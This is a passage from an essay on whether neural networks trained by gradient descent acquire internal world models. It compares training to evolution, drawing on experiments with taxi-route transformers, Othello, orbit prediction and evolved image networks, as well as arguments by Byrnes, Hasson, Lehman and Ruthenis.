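Their stricter tests compare whole continuations. Suppose two routes reach the same corner and have the same destination. Any directions that are legal after one are also legal after the other, so a network with a coherent map should accept the same continuations after both. The compression score measures how well it does this. When two routes differ in their current corner or destination, some continuations are legal after only one of them. Distinction precision is the share of the differences in the network's responses that are real,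 and distinction recall is the share of real differences that the network detects. A perfect map scores 1 on all three measures.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Intersection identified by probe | Compression | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Shortest, with altered street lengths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
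| Random | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The researchers also drew the street map implied by the third network's directions on 6,400 trips. It contained streets labelled north-west that ran east, and streets that would need bridges to cross others. When they instead added random errors to correct directions, at the same rate as the network's errors, the resulting map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the network's errors were not just occasional slips in using a correct map.

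The same weakness appeared when the researchers forced detours by sometimes replacing a network's chosen move with the legal move it had rated least likely. Replacing 1% of moves reduced the share of valid trips by the network trained on shortest routes from 99% to 66%, and replacing 10% reduced it to 6%. The network trained on random routes still produced valid trips about half the time when three quarters of its moves were replaced.

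The network trained on random routes had the most coherent map. The number of training examples alone does not seem to explain this. The random-route network had 91 million examples and the shortest-route network had 2.9 million, but the network trained with altered street lengths had 31 million, was as large as the random-route network, and had the lowest compression score of the three.

Vafa and colleagues found the same pattern in the board game Othello. A transformer trained on randomly generated games scored well on compression and distinction, while one trained on championship games scored badly and failed as soon as the researchers made it play moves it had not chosen. Championship games take more skill, but they cover fewer kinds of position because strong players avoid many legal moves. These results support the view that training on varied situations does more to produce a world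 model than training on difficult ones.

### The map inside the taxi network

Two years later, in *World Modeling in Transformers*, Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026) examined the internal activity of the network trained on random routes and reached a very different conclusion about its map. They found a distinct pattern of activity for nearly every intersection, then tested whether the network used these patterns. In one test, they edited the activity to represent the taxi as being next to its destination, and the network's next move was the one that would reach the destination from there. This worked in at least one case for 99.3% of the intersections they could test. That is a lenient standard, but few of these edits would succeed if the patterns did not influence the network's moves.

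To look for representations of streets inside the network, the researchers inserted the pattern for one intersection, gave the network a direction and recorded which intersection's pattern grew most. The correct next intersection ranked first for 77% of the streets they tested and in the top five for 93%. They also found activity that represented the direction of the destination. When they removed this activity, the network still made legal moves but rarely reached distant places.

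Beckmann and colleagues say the network's directions implied an impossible map because of how it stores the intersections. Each layer has 1,600 numbers to represent more than 4,500 intersections, and it uses only part of that capacity for them, so the patterns overlap. They are like radio stations on neighbouring frequencies. A strong signal drowns out the others, but when it weakens, another station comes through.

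The map-drawing trips often weakened the signal. The taxi usually started 9 moves from its destination in training, but typically 32 moves away in the test. The network made an illegal move on 8.5% of the test trips, mostly when the pattern for the true intersection was weak and other patterns interfered. In the worst cases, strengthening the correct pattern cut the probability of an illegal move by about three quarters.

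The compression test was sensitive to the same problem. Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of routes that ended at the same intersection. The network's activity represented the correct intersection after both routes in every pair, including the 94 pairs that failed the test. The failures came later, as the continuation made the whole trip long and unusual. When the researchers moved the destination farther away, which lengthened the continuations, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, even though the network still started from the correct intersection in almost every case.

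The evidence for an internal map is strong because changing the network's activity changed its choices accordingly. But this evidence comes only from the network trained on random routes. The two networks trained on shortest routes did much worse on every coherence test, and their maps may really be incoherent.

The two groups also set different standards for a world model. Vafa and colleagues consider one recovered only if the network accepts every legal sequence and no others. If a world model is instead information from which one can predict the effect of an action, the random-route network has one but cannot always use it. The selection theorems infer a model from good performance, but poor performance does not show that a model is missing, because a network with an accurate map can still lose track of its position.

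Training methods also matter. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025) used the same random routes but also trained the transformer to predict its own next internal state. The map implied by the transformer's directions was closer to the real one.

### Predicting orbits without a law of gravity

Coherence tests examine a network on the task it has learned. A scientist with a good theory can also apply it to new questions after seeing only a few examples. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested networks for this ability by measuring inductive bias, a learner's tendency to prefer some patterns over others when many fit the data.

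Their simplest case is a walker on a line of five positions who starts at the left end. The sequences "right" and "right, right, left" both end at the second position. The researchers gave each position a random label, 0 or 1, and trained the network further on 100 labelled sequences. If the network had learned to represent sequences by position, it should give the same label to any two that end in the same place. Across many random labellings, it should also distinguish sequences that end in different places.

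On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.48 for treating identical positions alike and 0.68 for telling different positions apart. One of the recurrent networks scored 0.78 and 0.92, respectively. Every network had predicted legal moves perfectly before this test.

In Othello, the transformer scored 0.70 and 0.62, and an untrained network of the same design scored 0.71 and 0.84. By this measure, training on 20 million games had not given the network a bias towards the state of the board. But the training made it much better at new tasks that depend on the board. For example, it judged which player had more pieces with 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for the untrained network. A network can therefore score low on this test and still have learned something useful about the board.

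When the researchers trained a network to reproduce the full board, it often got some squares wrong but still produced a board with the correct set of legal moves. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network similarly represented intersections with the same legal turns in similar ways. Vafa and colleagues treat this grouping of states by their legal moves as a sign of an incomplete world model, while Beckmann and colleagues point out that it makes many mix-ups harmless. Both can be right, because mixing up states with the same legal moves does no harm when predicting the next move but causes problems in any task that depends on the details.

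The best-known experiment in the paper concerns planets. The researchers simulated 10 million sequences of planets orbiting a sun and trained a transformer to predict the next positions. Its predictions accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then trained it further to predict the strength of the gravitational force on a planet, which by Newton's law is

F = G·m₁·m₂ / r²,

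where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. Finally, they used a program that searches for a formula to fit the network's answers. Five samples of solar systems gave five different formulas, none of them Newton's. One was proportional to cos(cos(2.19·m₁)), which does not include distance at all. When they gave a simple learning method the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered Newton's law every time.

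Missing information could explain part of the failure. The force on a planet depends on its mass, but the simulated planets do not pull on one another and the sun hardly moves, so it is almost impossible to infer a planet's mass from its path. The researchers reduced this problem by including two force values from each test system in the further training. They also tried pairs of bodies with similar masses, and the formula was still wrong.

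A more basic explanation is that the original task did not require Newton's law. Johannes Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them, and anyone who knows a planet's ellipse and its timing can predict where it will be. The law becomes necessary when something disturbs the orbit. If a collision changed a planet's velocity, Newton's law would give the new orbit, while someone who knew only the old ellipse would have to observe the planet again. The training data contained no such collisions, so the network could predict the orbits without a causal model, and the test gives no sign that it learned one.

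### Two networks, one skull

The taxi and orbit networks made errors that gave researchers reason to doubt the networks' internal models. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared two networks that behave identically but differ internally.

Each network draws a picture by taking the coordinates of each point and its distance from the centre, and returning a colour for that point. The researchers can draw the activity of each unit in the same way, so they can see how the network builds up the picture.

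One of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images. A visitor saw 15 images and chose one or more as parents, and a program mutated the networks that drew the chosen images to produce the next generation. The networks started small and could gain units and connections. Nobody had set a target, and after many generations one line of descent produced a picture of a skull.

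The researchers then took a network with the same layout, gave it random weights and trained it to copy the skull. They used gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts all the weights in the direction that reduces the error. The copy looks the same as the original.

In the evolved network, left-right symmetry appears in the early layers and persists through later ones, and separate units correspond to features such as the eyes and mouth. Kumar and colleagues call this a unified factored representation because the network stores each regularity once and keeps independent features apart. In the trained network, left-right symmetry appears only in the final layer. This network produces the same feature in several places and mixes it with unrelated ones, which the researchers call a fractured entangled representation.

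In the evolved network, changing a single weight can open the skull's mouth or make one eye wink, and the picture remains a skull. In the trained network, changing a single weight usually distorts the picture and breaks its symmetry. The evolved network is therefore a much better starting point for drawing a different skull.

This shows that the search process can affect a network's internal organisation even when the final behaviour is the same. No test of the two networks' outputs could have revealed the difference. But the experiment does not show which part of the process was responsible, because Picbreeder, unlike the copying task, had no fixed target, let networks grow and relied on human choices.

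Kumar and colleagues describe an older experiment in which Woolley and Stanley ran the same evolutionary program as Picbreeder, with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding the search. The resulting networks had more units and connections than the originals. This suggests that the fixed target matters more than whether the search uses mutation or gradient descent, although removing the human selectors also changed the process.

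The tidy result may be due mainly to the people who chose the images. People tend to like symmetry, and symmetry appeared in the skull's ancestry well before anything like a face. A visitor who kept choosing symmetrical images was also choosing networks in which one mechanism controlled both sides. Natural selection involves no such preference, so the skull is weak evidence about what evolution does in nature.

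The networks are also tiny, and each draws only one image. The trained network received the correct colour for every point, so learning that the two sides matched would not have helped it. A network that had to draw millions of different skulls might do better by storing symmetry once. Kumar and colleagues raise this possibility but leave it open.

Researchers have also looked for signs of the same problem in large models. When asked for the total of 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers, the language model GPT-3 answered correctly in all three trials. When asked about 3 chickens, 2 ducks and 4 geese, it answered 10 instead of 9 every time. GPT-4 did not make this mistake, but the researchers acknowledge that its correct answers do not show whether it uses one method of addition or several that happen to give the same result.

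*Towards Error-Centric Intelligence II* (2025) connects fracture with causality, arguing that two networks can match on everything observed and still predict different effects from an intervention. The skull experiment does not test this claim directly, because the researchers intervened on the networks' weights and not on anything in the world the networks describe.

### Current language models and agents

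The evidence from language models is also mixed. According to *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026), some studies have found game positions and geographical coordinates in the activity of transformers, while others have found failures in multi-step causal reasoning and in tracking a changing situation.

Many of those failures come from older models. In their 2024 study, Vafa and colleagues gave language models puzzles about three people in three seats. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a full set of clues, but its compression score was only 0.21, because when two sets of clues meant the same thing, it often gave different answers about which further clues were possible. In their 2025 study, they gave o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro the path of a planet and ten values of the force on it, without saying what the values represented.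 Most of the models' predictions for the remaining values were poor. Models like these can state Newton's law when asked, so the test measured whether they recognised when to apply it.

Newer systems are much more capable in unfamiliar settings. ARC-AGI-3 tests systems in environments they have not met before, so a program with one fixed sequence of moves would not get far. When the benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best score was below 1%. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* that the model had scored 62.7% with the benchmark's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test.

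That result is good evidence of competence, but it doesn't show how the network works internally. Richens and colleagues' theorem can't settle that question, because it requires a minimum performance on every goal, and 62.7% is an average.

The most direct evidence that a transformer uses an internal map still comes from much simpler systems, such as the taxi network. That network follows the design of GPT-2, a 2019 language model, and was trained only on routes through Manhattan. Beckmann and colleagues could check its internal map because they had the real map of Manhattan. To repeat their test on a model like Astra, researchers would first need to know what the model should represent in an unfamiliar environment.

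## Which part of machine learning corresponds to evolution

The network trained on random taxi routes acquired its map of Manhattan during training. One could compare this training to a species evolving a brain over many generations, or to a single driver learning a city. The choice matters because the evolutionary argument describes two processes. The outer process is a slow search that shapes the animal. The inner process is the faster learning or computation that the animal then does for itself. Researchers disagree about which parts of machine learning correspond to each.

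### Three comparisons

| What corresponds to evolution | What corresponds to a lifetime | Where a world model should come from | What memory should be |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | The trained network at work | Training builds it into the weights if the tasks are varied enough to require it | Activity that the network carries from one step to the next, if its observations leave out something it needs |
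| Engineers' search for better algorithms | Training | The network learns it from data, with a learning method that people designed | The weights, which stop changing when training ends |
| Pretraining on large and varied data | Working through one prompt | The weights hold what is the same across the data, and the network works out the rest from the prompt | The prompt and the activity it causes, which disappear afterwards |

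*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) compares evolution, which adjusts organisms for reproductive success, with training, which adjusts a network's weights for a high score. Most organisms, such as plants, only carry out routines that selection has given them. A human brain also searches through possible plans, so people can do things that none of their ancestors did, such as building computers. A trained network might likewise contain only routines, or it might predict the results of several plans and choose the best. A network that plans this way needs a world model to make the predictions.

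Hubinger and colleagues define such a planner by its internal structure rather than its results, because something can produce a result without searching. A bottle cap, for example, keeps water in a bottle. They use evolution to explain their concepts, but in a footnote they describe the comparison as only "an evocative analogy" and, to some extent, a proof that a search can produce something that itself searches.

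*Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, a 2021 essay by Steven Byrnes, compares evolution to the engineers instead. His example is a program that learns to play the video game Pac-Man. The genome corresponds to the code people wrote to train and run the program. A person's learning during life corresponds to the training, and an adult to the trained program. On this view, the taxi network is like the single driver.

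The last comparison applies to systems that continue to learn after their weights have stopped changing. Ku and colleagues used it when they likened in-weights learning to genetic evolution and in-context learning to an animal's plasticity. Lehman, Meyerson and colleagues (2025) likewise write in *Evolution and The Knightian Blindspot of Machine Learning* that in-context learning can be seen as a form of meta-learning, or learning how to learn, that emerged without anyone designing it.

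The same training method can fit different rows of the table, depending on what stays the same throughout training. The blind navigation agents trained in many houses, and could then record the layout of a new house during a single trip. Agents trained in one house, whose layout never changed, just memorised its routes. Training in many houses therefore resembles the evolution of an animal that can learn its way around, while training in one house resembles an animal getting to know its home.

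### Engineers as designers

Byrnes argues that at least one of three claims about artificial general intelligence, a machine with abilities as broad as a person's, will probably turn out to be false. The claims are that an automated search will find the final program, that the search will do most of the design work, and that the final program will be intelligent without further help from the search.

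He points out that engineers built flying machines by studying birds and aerodynamics rather than by breeding machines for many generations. He also wrote in 2021 that people had directly invented every well-known learning algorithm. His explanation was that automated search is best for programs that run quickly but are too complicated to write by hand, such as one that labels photographs, which needs countless details about the shapes and colours of things. A learning algorithm, by contrast, may run for weeks on a supercomputer but works by a few simple principles, such as that something seen once is likely to be seen again.

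If Byrnes is right, one step of the evolutionary argument does not apply to training. Selection favoured learning because no inherited rule suited every place and generation. A network's designers supply its learning method, so training does not have to produce one.

Byrnes admits that GPT-3, a language model from 2020, is a partial exception, since it is in a sense a learning algorithm that an automated search found. He doubts that this kind of learning is enough for general intelligence. A person working on a hard problem keeps changing what she knows, and he thinks that without these changes she would be like an amnesiac. GPT-3's weights stay fixed while it answers. The prompt partly makes up for this, because the network can use anything it has already written there, but a new prompt starts without that text.

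Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, makes a related objection. He disputes the prediction that AI systems will suddenly become much more capable, as humans did in a short time by evolutionary standards. Assuming two updates a second and a generation of 20 years, he estimates that a brain makes about 1.2 billion updates for each one evolution makes. In most animals, everything the brain has learned is lost when the animal dies. Humans pass some of it on through culture, and even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture advances about 100,000 times as fast as biological evolution.

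These figures are rough because they depend on counting one update to a brain as at least equal to one generation of selection, and nobody has measured either. But the contrast with machine learning would hold even if the figures were far off. Developers use most of their computing power to adjust the weights of one large network, and they keep the result. Pope cites a meta-learning method whose inner process used 10 to 40 times as much computation as its outer process. Later researchers got about the same performance after removing almost all of the inner process.

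An animal species that cannot pass on what its members learn can improve only by producing better learners or better inborn behaviour. Training a model does not have this restriction, because it keeps what the model has learned as well as its ability to learn.

### What fits in a genome

Evolution also has little room to store knowledge. The human genome has about three billion letters, each with four possible values, so it holds at most six billion bits. *Direct-fit to nature* (Hasson, Nastase and Goldstein, 2020) puts the number of adjustable synapses, the connections between nerve cells, at over 100 trillion. Even if each synapse took only one bit to set and the genome specified nothing else, it could set only about one synapse in 17,000. The neuroscientist Anthony Zador called this limit the genomic bottleneck in 2019.

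Genes therefore have to encode rules that apply to many connections at once, such as which types of cell connect to each other. These rules can produce innate behaviour, such as a newborn gazelle running from a lion, but they cannot contain a map of every valley where an animal might be born. The animal has to learn such details from experience, and evolution can specify only the ability to learn them.

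The bottleneck is much less severe for small nervous systems. The nematode worm with 302 neurons has roughly 7,000 synapses. Listing the two neurons that each synapse connects would take about 126,000 bits, less than 0.1% of what the worm's genome can hold.

Training adjusts every weight in a network directly, so it has no comparable bottleneck. The language model GPT-2, for example, had about 1.5 billion weights and learned from 40 gigabytes of text, according to Hasson and colleagues. That is roughly 200 bits of text for each weight. Much of the text is predictable, so the useful information is less than this, but it is still far more than the genome's one bit for every 17,000 synapses. In this respect, training is more like a lifetime of experience than like evolution.

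The bottleneck also means that a large-brained animal needs to learn the details of its surroundings even if they never change, because they do not fit in its genome. A large network can often store such details in its weights during training, so designers who want it to keep learning while in use have to vary its surroundings, as Wijmans and colleagues did with their houses.

### Mutations and gradients

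Mutations occur whether or not they would help, whereas gradient descent changes every weight in the direction that reduces the error. Hasson and colleagues trained a small network with about 180,600 weights. One gradient calculation finds the direction for every weight, while changing one weight at a time to find them would take about 180,600 trials.

Natural selection works with less information than gradient descent. An animal's number of offspring depends on all its genes and a good deal of luck, so it is not enough to identify which gene made the difference. But mutations can change any part of an animal, including its brain's structure and how it learns, while gradient descent normally adjusts the connections in a layout that engineers have already chosen.

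Lehman and colleagues point out that brains have many connections from later stages of processing back to earlier ones. Most leading network designs restrict such connections because they make training slow or unstable. Gradient methods also have difficulty linking an action to a much later result, because the gradient can shrink or grow out of control as it is calculated back through time. This is a particular problem for memory, since a stored fact may not be useful until thousands of steps later. Evolution does not have to calculate gradients across an animal's life, although separating helpful changes from lucky ones still takes enough evidence.

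Learning and selection can nevertheless follow the same equation. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) cites a proof that a model of reinforcement learning, as its steps become very small, approaches the replicator equation of evolutionary game theory:

rate of change of x = x·(f − f̄).

Here x is the share of the population that uses a strategy, f is the strategy's payoff and f̄ is the average payoff. Suppose that 20% of birds dig for grubs and get a payoff of 3, while the rest pick berries and get 1. The average payoff is 1.4, so the share of diggers initially grows at a rate of 0.2 × (3 − 1.4) = 0.32. In the learning version, x is the probability that a single bird will dig, and this probability initially grows at the same rate.

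The paper treats this as a formal equivalence between a basic framework of machine learning and a basic principle of evolution. However, the replicator equation describes only how the shares of existing strategies change. It has no term for mutation, so it cannot explain how a new strategy or kind of brain first appears.

### Fitting without a model

Hasson and colleagues challenge the argument for world models more directly. They hold that evolution, brains and artificial networks all succeed by what they call direct fit, in which many small adjustments suit behaviour to the cases encountered without identifying the rules that produced those cases. An observer may mistake the result for an elegant design.

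The main illustration is a network that learns a sine wave. It was trained on 10,000 points with horizontal positions between −5 and 5, then tested on new points between −15 and 15. Its predictions were as good as the correct formula's inside the original range but poor outside it. The network had learned to interpolate, or fill in between known cases, but could not extrapolate beyond them.

In a second test, the curve was a sine wave only between −5 and 5 and varied arbitrarily on either side. The sine formula failed outside the central section, but the network, trained on 30,000 points from the whole range, predicted new points accurately throughout that range. Hasson and colleagues argue that the real world is more like this second curve, because few simple rules hold across all of it. An animal or network that has sampled its world densely enough will seldom have to extrapolate.

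Hasson and colleagues use face recognition as an example. One network trained on 200 million photographs of 8 million people scored between 95% and 99% on common tests, which they attribute to how densely the photographs covered the ways faces vary. They expect a network trained only on Western faces to do worse with East Asian ones, as people with similar experience do.

Direct fit requires a world with stable structure and a learner that samples it widely. The learner also needs a great many adjustable parameters, a suitable objective and some constraint that discourages it from fitting accidental details. Without structure in the data, a large network can memorise every example and still fail on new ones, as happened when researchers trained one on photographs with randomly shuffled labels.

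*Parallel development of object recognition in newborn chicks and deep neural networks* proposes that a chick's visual system learns by direct fit, gradually adapting to how the chick's view changes from moment to moment, without first learning simple rules about objects. The paper's simulations suggest that this method could work, but they don't show that chicks use it.

Interpolation is easy to define for a point on a line but much harder for a photograph. Each photograph in the face experiment had 145,200 numbers, and a new photograph will differ from every earlier one in many of them. Whether it lies "between" familiar cases depends on which differences matter, and the network had to learn that. Direct fit may therefore require the network to discover a good deal of structure, even if nobody could state it as a short rule.

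A network can also fit cases without a rule and still end up with a world model. Beckmann and colleagues found that the taxi network, which was trained on a very dense sample of random routes, used an internal map. Its errors also fit Hasson and colleagues' account, since the map became less reliable on trips much longer than those in training.

Causal questions are harder to answer by dense sampling alone. In the example of wind and fruit, an animal that had watched a million windy days would still expect too much fruit to fall when it shook the branch itself, if it treated shaking as another case of a moving branch. It would need days on which something other than the wind moved the branch, or some knowledge of ripeness. A learner that samples the results of its own actions can get this evidence, so direct fit is most plausible as a source of causal knowledge in systems that act.

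### Change that nobody foresaw

Lehman and colleagues raise almost the opposite objection. They argue that sampling the past, however densely, cannot prepare a system for everything that will happen, and that evolution handles unforeseen events much better than machine learning does. Their main example is the zebra mussel, which travelled from Europe to the Great Lakes in ships' ballast tanks in the late 1980s. Its ancestors had never lived there, but it spread rapidly, displaced native species and clogged water pipes.

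They attribute such robustness to the way evolution tests organisms. Reproduction keeps producing different forms, each a bet about future conditions. Because other organisms are part of those conditions, a new form changes the test for the others, as Bedau had argued. The test also never ends. Trilobites did well for over 200 million years before they died out, while the coelacanth, a fish, has lasted 400 million.

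Machine learning usually differs from evolution in that developers collect problems in advance, train one system on them and then release it into a world that keeps changing. Some systems do face changing opponents. AlphaZero, for example, played against itself, so its opponent improved as it did, but the rules of the game stayed the same.

Standard reinforcement learning also has a definite horizon. It maximises a total in which later rewards count for less:

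R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

With a discount factor γ of 0.99, a reward 100 steps later counts for 37% of its value, and one 1,000 steps later for about 0.004%. A system trained this way has almost no incentive to avoid a disaster 1,000 steps ahead. Training also normally averages over separate episodes, so it can favour a strategy that does well on average but would eventually lead to ruin in one continuous life.

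In an invented example, a bold plant leaves 3 surviving offspring in an ordinary generation, and a cautious plant leaves 2. In one generation out of 50, on average, a new disease kills every bold plant and spares the cautious ones. The bold plant still leaves 2.94 offspring on average, so it does better on average than the cautious plant. But the probability that a bold line lasts 200 generations is 0.98 to the power of 200, or less than 2%.

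The example also shows a weakness in the argument that evolution has foresight. Without disease, bold plants multiply one and a half times as fast, so after 20 generations they outnumber the cautious ones by over 3,000 to 1. If both compete for one small field, the cautious plants may die out before the disease arrives. They are more likely to survive if some populations live apart, because disease can then wipe out the bold populations and leave the cautious ones to spread.

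Survivors also give too favourable an impression, because biologists notice the mussels that clog pipes but not the animals that died in the ballast tanks or soon after leaving them. The Great Lakes were new to the zebra mussel, but they are fresh water, like much of its European range, so its success there may not have required much adaptation.

Lehman and colleagues anticipate the objection that larger networks will generalise well enough. In their example, a forager finds an unfamiliar mushroom that shares features with several edible ones. Interpolating from known mushrooms would lead the forager to eat it, but leaving it alone is more sensible because the forager doesn't know what it is and a mistake could be fatal. They grant that broad training data have made language models useful in many open-ended settings, and that the failures of current models keep changing. Their point about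 unfamiliar tasks has to allow for later progress, such as the rapid rise in scores on ARC-AGI-3.

They are also sceptical that meta-learning solves the problem. Usually, a researcher chooses a family of tasks and the network practises on many of them. The network's best strategy is to identify which of the familiar tasks it has been given and carry out the solution it learned in training. Lange and Sprekeler's lever networks are an example, since they only had to find out whether the risky lever was good in the current life. A network can do this very well and still be unable to learn a kind of task that its designers never imagined.

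*Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light* divides adaptation into two parts. One improves solutions to a problem that is already well defined, and the other generates new solutions, new ways of living and even new objectives. The paper argues that biological adaptation needs both.

Unforeseen change may not favour a world model. Mussels have no brain, and a toad follows a simple rule of snapping at small moving things and avoiding large ones. Lehman and colleagues describe such rules as robust because they are simple. They also point out that extra fuel can help an aircraft cope with many unforeseen emergencies. An animal's fat reserves may help it similarly. A detailed model of familiar conditions can be less useful than such reserves, or even harmful, if the animal keeps trusting it after the world has changed.

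### How a model could grow

Neither objection explains how a process that only rewards results could produce a world model. *Convergence Towards World-Models*, an essay by Thane Ruthenis, offers an explanation that covers evolution, gradient descent and competition between companies.

The system starts with no knowledge and acts on simple rules that link an observation to an action. Feedback strengthens the rules that work. Suppose a farmer tries many rules for opening a sluice gate, keeps the ones that lead to better harvests, and ends up opening the gate whenever the soil is dry. Her rule contains some information about how soil, water and crops are connected, even if she has never thought about that connection.

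Simple rules work less well when the result is further from the action. If the water takes two days to reach the field, the farmer also has to consider the rain that may fall in the meantime and the neighbours who may divert the water. If every variable has three direct causes, its value one step ahead depends on three present values, its value two steps ahead on up to nine, and its value five steps ahead on up to 243. Ruthenis notes that many of these influences may cancel out, in which case a simpler summary is enough.

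Once a system has acquired one link in the chain, it can use rules about the next link, and feedback on those rules adds more information. The model can therefore grow outwards from what the system observes and does. Eventually, one of the rules may be to plan by searching the model for actions that would bring about a certain result. No step requires the outer process to understand the model, so a blind search could in principle produce such a model.

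The main gap in this account is that it assumes the process can identify which rules contributed to a good result. Ruthenis acknowledges assuming that this is solved "somehow". This problem is easier for gradient descent than for natural selection, but hard for both if the result comes long after the action.

Ruthenis himself explains that growth can also stop early. If the farmer already gets most of the possible harvest by keeping the water at a certain mark beside the gate, a rule based on the crops themselves will improve her results only slightly and may never replace the old one. The orbit network seems to have stopped similarly, since it predicted planets' positions almost perfectly without applying Newton's law.

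Ruthenis goes further and expects a system to learn as much as it can about its surroundings, because any part of them might turn out to affect its score. That seems too strong, since the blind navigation agents kept less information about detours that led nowhere, and an animal that stored every correlation would need a brain that used a great deal of energy.

Another defence of world models comes from the selection theorems, which start from an agent's performance and make no assumptions about whether mutation, gradient descent or an engineer produced the agent. Suppose that a network learned everything by direct fit and does nearly as well as possible at every goal up to a certain depth. The theorem by Richens, Abel and colleagues then implies that someone could recover an approximate model of the network's environment from its choices. This would be true even if Hasson and colleagues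 are right about how the network learned.

The theorems do not answer Lehman and colleagues in the same way. Richens and Everitt's agents face changes to a fixed list of variables, and they know what each change is. A new predator or disease may add a variable that was not on the list. An agent could meet the theorem's conditions perfectly and still have no information about that variable.

### What carries over to machines

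Whether a capacity is useful or necessary depends on the task and on what the system can sense, so these parts of the argument apply under all three comparisons. An animal and a network both benefit from memory if situations that look alike require different actions. The choice of comparison matters mainly when judging whether the search will find the capacity.

If training corresponds to evolution, the existence of animals that remember and plan shows that a search can produce these abilities even when they are not its objective. Training has an advantage over natural selection because gradients provide more information about each change. But animals evolved under pressures that a training run may lack, including small genomes and rivals that kept changing. Without some substitute for these pressures, training may produce a model that stores answers instead of the learner we would expect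 from the evolutionary argument.

If training corresponds to a lifetime, the argument that selection favours learning no longer predicts what training will do, and at most helps explain why engineers choose designs that can learn. Evidence about what training produces should then come from animals learning during their lives, such as the rats and crows. These animals clearly learn associations, but the experiments have not settled whether they form causal models, so they offer limited support for expecting causal models in networks. The prediction about memory also changes, because engineers decide whether a network can carry information forward and training determines what it carries.

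If pretraining corresponds to evolution and a prompt to a lifetime, the part of the evolutionary argument about when learning beats a fixed response carries over best. Its predictions mostly matched whether Ku and colleagues' transformers relied on their weights or on the prompt, although the transformers kept learning in context even when perfect prompts made it unnecessary. The part about unforeseen change carries over least well. A language model that handles an unusual prompt well may have learned something new from it, or may be applying what it learned from many similar tasks in pretraining. Distinguishing the two requires knowing what was in the pretraining data.
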